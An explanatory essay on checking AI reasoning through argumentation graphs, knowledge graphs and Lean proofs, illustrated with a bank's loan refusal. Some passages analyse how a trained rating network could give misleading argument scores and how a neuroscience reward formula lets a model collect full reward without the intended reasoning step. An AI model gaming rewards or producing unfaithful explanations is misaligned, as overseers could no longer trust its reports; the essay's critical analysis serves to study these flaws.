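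In tests by Han and colleagues with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ArgRAG scored at least 3.4 points lower in all six settings than the model did when simply given the same passages. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, ArgRAG was right 63.5% of the time with five passages per claim, compared with 76.5% for the model. One likely reason is that ArgRAG gives a careless headline the same initial strength as a careful correction. Rating the passages individually raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC to 68.0%, still well below the model's 76.5%.

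Han and colleagues propose another method, in which a second model rates how credible each passage is. When two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article below it said vomiting had caused a tear. The article's text had a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline. Given this information, DeepSeek changed its answer from an incorrect yes to a correct no.

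On a set of questions with conflicting sources, this method was right 80.3% of the time, against 78.2% for the model given only the passages. But the language model makes the final decision after reading the passages, their ratings and the list of those that survived. It can ignore the graph, so the method lacks the guarantee that made ArgLLMs attractive.

### Correcting a policy

When an employee changes a rating in Ana's graph, the correction helps only Ana, so the next applicant with the same problem has to complain again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system that avoids this by building a general graph for each possible decision before any cases arrive. Each argument has a condition that specifies when it applies. For a new case, a language model extracts the relevant facts, software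 removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD scores the rest.

The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model built the graphs from four clinical guidelines. The researchers made up 360 patients who differed in five facts, including age and the location of the tumour, and compared the scores for nine treatments with labels based on rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels and the worst matched only 44.3%. The better of two language models matched 87.8% when asked directly. Versions of ArgEval that also rated each treatment in general did particularly badly, probably because a good treatment may still be wrong for a particular patient.

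To test corrections, Dejl and colleagues examined the recommendations for one patient from a version with middling results. They changed the ratings of the arguments about one course of radiotherapy and clarified the definitions of two facts that matter for surgery. Across all 360 patients, the share of matching labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

Bad corrections can therefore spread to other cases as easily as good ones. The researchers knew the right answers, and their patients were much more alike than real patients are. If the bank lowered its general rating for missed repayments after Ana's complaint, it would also approve people who had simply not paid. It would be better to add a condition that excludes payments that failed because of the bank's own error.

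### Who would move the slider

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that lets people make such challenges to an ArgLLM. A user enters a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the European Union before 2030, and sees the graph. The user can then change the ratings with sliders, add supporters and attackers with buttons, and upload documents for the model to draw on. The application generates at most two layers of arguments to avoid overwhelming people.

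None of the papers that introduced ArgLLMs, MArgE, ArgEval and ArgLLM-App reports a study with users, and the first three leave one for future work. They therefore don't show whether people would notice a bad rating, or whether people's corrections would make verdicts more accurate. In the study by Bogani and colleagues, people who could correct a concept bottleneck missed most of its mistakes about sparrows, and it is easier to check whether a sparrow has a striped chest than whether an argument deserves a rating of 0.85.

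### Faithful to the ratings

In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) describe verdicts of this kind as faithful "by construction" to the arguments and scores. This holds for the scores, because anyone can repeat the calculation, but less so for the arguments, because DF-QuAD doesn't process their text. Swapping the wording of Ana's two arguments while leaving the ratings and links in place would not change the verdict. The wording matters only if it influenced the ratings, which come from an unexplained network.

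If the bank's model sees Ana's whole file, it might give the argument "she missed three repayments" a score of 0.85 with her postcode and 0.60 with another. Neither a single graph nor a single letter would reveal this bias. But if an inspector changed the postcode and ran the model again, the bias would show up as a change in that argument's score.

The number of arguments a model writes on each side can also bring its own judgment of the claim into the graph. The 2026 study let Qwen3-8B write any number of arguments on each side, kept every claim's starting score at 0.5, and allowed "uncertain" as a third verdict. The verdict was right for 55.5% of 750 claims when every argument had the same rating, so that only the number on each side counted, and for 58.5% with the model's own ratings. On AVeriTeC the ratings made almost no difference. Such a graph doesn't show why the model wrote, say,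 four arguments for a claim and two against.

Freedman and colleagues then trained the model to give better ratings. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so back-propagation can trace an error in the verdict back through the formula to the ratings that caused it. The best trained version reached 67.7% on the 750 claims, compared with 65.9% for the best model that answered directly. On AVeriTeC, the best trained version scored 47.1% and the best direct model 48.5%, averaged over the three verdicts. This improves on the GPT-4o result because the system is about as accurate as answering directly, without a separate rating of the claim.

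However, this training rewards ratings that lead to the right verdict, whether or not they measure the quality of an argument. Because the rating network sees the claim along with each argument, it could learn to judge whether the claim is true and then give high ratings to the arguments that support its judgment. The ratings would then be mislabeled, much like the concept scores in a leaking concept bottleneck, which carry information other than the concepts they are named for.

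One of the study's tests suggests that something like this may have happened. GPT-5 wrote sets of four arguments in descending order of quality, and the researchers checked how well the ratings followed that order. The untrained model's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with that order, compared with 0.71 for the most accurate trained version. Adding penalties for misordered and inconsistent ratings raised the correlation to 0.92 but reduced accuracy on the 750 claims from 67.7% to 58.4%. A version trained on arguments from a different model showed no such loss, so accuracy and correct ordering don't always conflict. A bank that trained its ratings on past loans would need to run the same check, since accurate verdicts alone wouldn't show that the ratings measured the quality of the arguments Ana was reading.

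## Checking a model's claims against knowledge graphs and proof checkers

An ArgLLM's ratings come from a neural network, so they can be wrong in ways that nobody reading the arguments would notice. Engineers can instead check what a model writes with tools outside the model. A knowledge graph, which stores facts as named links between entities, can confirm that Ana missed three repayments. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. A loan decision can go wrong in its facts or its reasoning, and each tool checks only one of these.

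### Two links to a brother

*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes RoG, a system that uses a knowledge graph to answer questions such as "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?"

1. A language model plans a route, meaning a sequence of relations that should lead to the answer. Here it is *child of*, then *has son*.
2. Search software starts at Justin Bieber in the graph and follows every link that fits the plan. *Child of* leads to Jeremy Bieber, and *has son* leads from there to Jaxon Bieber.
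3. The language model reads the question and the retrieved paths and writes the answer, Jaxon Bieber.

With $q$ for the question, $z$ for a plan, $\mathcal{G}$ for the graph and $a$ for the answer, the probability of an answer is

$$P(a \mid q, \mathcal{G}) = \sum_z P(a \mid q, z, \mathcal{G})\,P(z \mid q)$$

The last factor is the planning step, and the factor before it covers retrieval and answering. The third step is necessary because a plan can also retrieve paths that don't answer the question. Jeremy Bieber's sons include Justin, so the search also finds a path from Justin back to himself, which the model has to discard.

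Luo and colleagues tested RoG on two standard question sets, WebQSP and CWQ, whose questions require following up to four links in Freebase, a graph of about 126 million facts. They reported better results than earlier systems. One older method, which turned each question into a formal query and ran it on the graph, got its first answer right for 73.0% of the WebQSP questions but only 36.9% of the harder CWQ questions. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymActive*, reported strong accuracy on such tests with fewer searches of the graph. All these scores measure only whether the answer was correct, not whether the path was a good reason for it or whether the model used that path.

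### When the path is true and the answer isn't

Luo and colleagues call a plan "faithful" if the graph contains a path that follows it from the question to the answer. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the third of the four tests, because it concerns the graph and not what the model did. The path may also be a poor reason for the answer. In another of their examples, the question is who Alice's child is. The plan is *married to*, then *father of*, and the graph contains the facts that Alice is married to Bob and that Bob is the father of Charlie. RoG answers "Charlie". But Charlie may be Bob's child from an earlier marriage, in which case the answer is false even though both facts are true. In Toulmin's terms, the graph supplies the data, but the warrant, that a husband's children are also his wife's, has an obvious exception.

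Training can teach a model plans like this. RoG's planner learns from the shortest paths between the question and the known answer, whatever relations those paths use. If Alice and Charlie were born in the same town, a path through the town would be just as short, so training would treat it as equally good.

A graph can also be missing facts. If Freebase had no entry for Jaxon Bieber, the search would return only Justin, but that would not mean Justin has no brother. Luo and colleagues hope that graphs will give language models up-to-date knowledge, but a graph goes out of date once people stop updating it, and Google had closed Freebase to new entries in 2015.

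Wrong facts are harder to notice than missing ones. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, had a language model extract 8,000 facts from a textbook. Two other models judged each fact, and only facts that both accepted went into the graph. This removed 1,843 facts, or 23%. Some errors can still get through because both models can make the same mistake. One of the paper's example links states that dopamine inhibits the striatum, a region deep in the brain, but dopamine makes some neurons there less active and others more active, depending on their receptors. Any path through this link would look sound to a reader who didn't know that.

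They also used the graph to train a model's written reasoning. A correct answer earned an extra reward if the reasoning mentioned concepts on the path. If it mentions $k$ of the path's $m$ concepts, and $k$ is at least 2, the extra reward is

$$\min\Big(\big(0.8\,\tfrac{k}{m} + 0.3\big)\,\rho,\; 0.8\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is 1 unless the text repeats itself. The reward training used paths with two links, which connect three concepts. Mentioning two of the three gives 0.53 + 0.3 = 0.83, already above the cap of 0.8. The question will usually name the first concept and the answer the last, so a model can earn the full reward without mentioning the one in between, which is the step the training was meant to teach. The formula also ignores the relations, so "excites" earns as much as "inhibits".

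Stephen and Jha report that their fairly small model outperformed a leading general model on neuroscience questions. But they generated the questions from the same graph, so a wrong fact that got past the filter could also be in the answer key.

### Changing a fact to see what happens

Even a path that fully supports the answer may have played no part in producing it. In RoG's third step, the model receives the question as well as the paths, and Justin Bieber is famous enough that the model may have learned his brother's name in training, so it could give the name without using the path.

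An engineer can check whether the model used the path by editing the graph. The first test is to replace Jaxon with an invented name, Oskar. If the model answers "Oskar", it used the path. If it still answers "Jaxon", it relied on memory. The second test is to delete the link. A model that depends on the graph should then report that it can't find a brother. The third is to keep the names but change *has son* to *has neighbour*. If the model still gives the final name on the path, it isn't using the relation, and so isn't following the argument. The third test works best with invented people, because the model can't answer questions about them from memory.

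A model that passes these tests will also repeat every mistake in the graph. For someone like Ana this is an advantage, because correcting the graph will correct the answer. Older systems that run a formal query guarantee that corrections carry through, since their answer is whatever the query returns. But Luo and colleagues note that the query a model writes often fails to run, and then the system gives no answer.

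NeuroSymActive offers less of a guarantee. It converts the retrieved paths into lists of numbers that steer a language model, so the model never reads the path that a user sees. However, it can ask a person for help when it is unsure, for example about whether a path is valid. Each question has a cost, and the system learns to maximise

$$\text{accuracy} - \beta \times (\text{number of questions}) \times (\text{cost per question})$$

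A person could point out that Charlie may not be Alice's child. But in Fu and colleagues' approach, the system requests human input only when its own estimate of its uncertainty is high.

With a knowledge graph, the bank could support the facts behind its refusal of Ana by citing a link from her account to each missed payment. She could then follow the links and dispute the records. As with an ontology, though, the rule for refusing her because of those payments would have to come from elsewhere.

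### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that software can check. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that programs work as intended, and mathematicians soon adopted it. The bank could write Ana's refusal as a short Lean proof. Leaving out the lines that declare the vocabulary, it would be:

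```
axiom missed : MissedThree ana
axiom policy : ∀ x, MissedThree x → Refuse x
theorem refusal : Refuse ana := policy ana missed
```

The first line is the assumption that Ana missed three repayments. The second is the assumption that the bank refuses every applicant *x* who missed three repayments. The third contains the conclusion and, after `:=`, its proof.

Lean treats a proof as a piece of code and the statement it proves as that code's type, the kind of thing it is. `policy` works like a function that takes an applicant and a proof that this applicant missed three repayments, and returns a proof that the bank refuses the applicant. A small program called the kernel checks that the types match. If someone replaced `missed` with a proof that Carla had missed three repayments, the kernel would reject the third line, even if it looked sensible. The kernel checks longer proofs the same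 way.

The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever or whatever wrote it. A language model can make thousands of wrong attempts without harm, because the kernel rejects them. A reader has to trust only the kernel, the assumptions and the statement of the theorem. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. When Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, it also ran the proof through a second checker, nanoda, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

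Lean can also list what a proof assumes. Programmers can write `sorry` in place of a missing step, but a finished proof must contain none. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that its proof contains no `sorry` and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean can also check proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 has about 17 million lines. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on it and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the proof.

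### Solving 3-SAT slightly faster

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how much such a check settles, and what it leaves for people to do. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each of which mentions up to three of them, such as "$x_1$ is yes, or $x_4$ is no, or $x_7$ is yes". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ attempts. Faster methods existed, but they still took exponential time, and the hypothesis was that this would always be so. In the version that *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

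$$2^{cn}L^{O(1)}$$

where $L$ is the length of the puzzle. Hundreds of papers assumed the hypothesis in order to show that other problems were hard.

On 26 October, OpenAI published an algorithm that one of its models had found. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives the new bound as

$$2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The square root of $\log n$ grows without limit, so for large enough $n$ the exponent falls below $cn$, however small $c$ is. But it grows extremely slowly: ignoring constants, the exponent is divided by 10 for a puzzle with $2^{100}$ variables and by 20 for one with $2^{400}$. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this general kind can't beat the older methods below about $2^{6000}$ variables, so although the result disproves the hypothesis,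 it doesn't help anyone solve a puzzle.

The model found the proof on 16 October and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Three scientists then spent ten days making it readable, as GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports. Anthropic released its own proof, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, within hours of OpenAI's announcement. Its model had found nearly the same argument, also on 16 October. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news on their complexity theory blog in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Other researchers published simpler proofs within days.

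### What the statement leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Anthropic warns in its documentation for the VP ≠ VNP proof that this doesn't show the statement captures everything the accompanying paper claims. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is a mild example. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but someone who knew only that "the proof passed Lean" would assume Lean had checked the stronger one.

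Even the hypothesis has more than one formal version. To refute the original, one only has to show that for every $c$ there is some algorithm that runs in time $2^{cn}L^{O(1)}$, and the algorithm can be different for each $c$. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* distinguishes this from the uniform version, which rules out a single algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI's algorithm refutes both versions, but a Lean proof that supplied a different algorithm for each $c$ would refute only the original. The two theorems are easy to confuse because they differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is".

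Worse mistakes can go unnoticed in definitions. A proof file that states anything about running time has to define what counts as one step. If a careless definition let an algorithm search a table of $2^n$ entries in one step, it would be easy to prove that 3-SAT can be solved quickly under that definition, and the proof checker's kernel would accept the proof.

People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2.

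### Valid, understood, discovered

When Anthropic released its proof that VP ≠ VNP, it noted in the documentation that no human mathematician had checked it. The proof was still valid, but people want more from a proof than a guarantee that the theorem is true.

People still have to understand a proof after a checker has accepted it. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an OpenAI proof that settled a question Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it came with a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, about an earlier geometry result, the mathematician Thomas Bloom similarly describes people's role in discussing, digesting and improving the AI's proof as vital.

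Understanding a proof is useful because it lets people get more out of it than its theorem. Strassle showed that the 3-SAT algorithms also speed up the simulation of a much more general kind of computer, and got a stronger result by using a part of the proof that handles more than 3-SAT. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* found that the refutation also disproves a related hypothesis, which neither company's paper had mentioned. To try to rescue the papers that had relied on the old assumption, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose a weaker one in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. It rules out only algorithms that run in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms aren't that fast, so many of the old results can survive in a weaker form.

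People may also want to know how the model found the proof. A finished proof rarely shows this, because it leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for trying one idea before another. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the hypothesis's originators, told AFP (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard) that the thought process behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution, and that access to the model is the closest anyone can get to that process. He, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams are organising a review of OpenAI's proof and asked the company for all its raw data.

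Companies differ in what they publish about how their models found a proof. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI released ten earlier proofs with Lean files and a document in which a model reconstructed, from unpublished reasoning, how the proofs had been found. Yuen found this document opaque. With its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic published verbatim excerpts of what Claude wrote while working. Excerpts are better evidence than a reconstruction, but somebody selected them, and written reasoning can leave out what led to an answer. Lean only checks the proof itself, so it can't verify an account of how the proof was found.

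The 3-SAT algorithm works regardless of how the model found it, but the inspector at the bank still needs to know whether Ana's postcode influenced the refusal.

### Why a bank can't do the same

Finding the shortest route is a useful intermediate case between mathematics and lending. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, anyone with the data could check the length, but proving that no shorter trip existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. The proof applies to the distances in the data, so if a bridge closes, a driver may be better off with another route even though the proof is still valid.

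Ana's three-line proof has the same limitation, and its assumptions are much less certain than a table of distances. Mathematicians broadly agree on the axioms behind Fermat's Last Theorem, but `policy` is an axiom only because the bank wrote it down. If the bank had written the opposite policy, Lean would just as readily accept a proof that Ana should get the loan. Records of loan defaults might persuade people that the bank's version is sensible, but they would show what borrowers usually do, and the rule in Lean has to hold for every applicant.

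The facts are incomplete as well. The statement of a theorem contains everything relevant to it, but Ana's file doesn't record why her payments failed. The proof would be valid whether or not `missed` was true.

Exceptions cause the most trouble. Suppose Ana shows that the payments failed through the bank's own error, and the bank adds this fact and a rule for such cases:

```
axiom error : BankError ana
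axiom exception : ∀ x, BankError x → ¬ Refuse x
```

The sign `¬` means "not". Lean can now prove that the bank does *not* refuse Ana, but it can still prove that the bank refuses her, because new assumptions never cancel an old proof. Lean can prove anything from a contradiction, including that 0 = 1, so the whole policy is now useless. In one of Dung's argument graphs, Ana's objection would instead have defeated the bank's argument.

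The bank could rewrite `policy` to apply only when there was no bank error. For every applicant it refuses, it would then have to establish that no error occurred. It would also need another rewrite for people who missed payments while in hospital. Doctors face the same difficulty with rules such as not giving tetracycline to young children, which they may rightly break to save a life. Lawmakers often avoid long lists of exceptions by using words like "reasonable", but then somebody has to judge whether the word fits the case, and Lean can only take that judgement as another assumption.

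Proof checking still has uses in a bank. Marra and colleagues describe symbolic layers that check a system's outputs as it runs and can restrict, repair or reject them. The guarantees these layers give are relative to a formal specification. Such a layer could stop any refusal letter whose stated reasons don't justify a refusal under the written policy, or any loan to someone below the legal age. As with proofs about the self-driving car, these guarantees are only useful if the network reads its input correctly.
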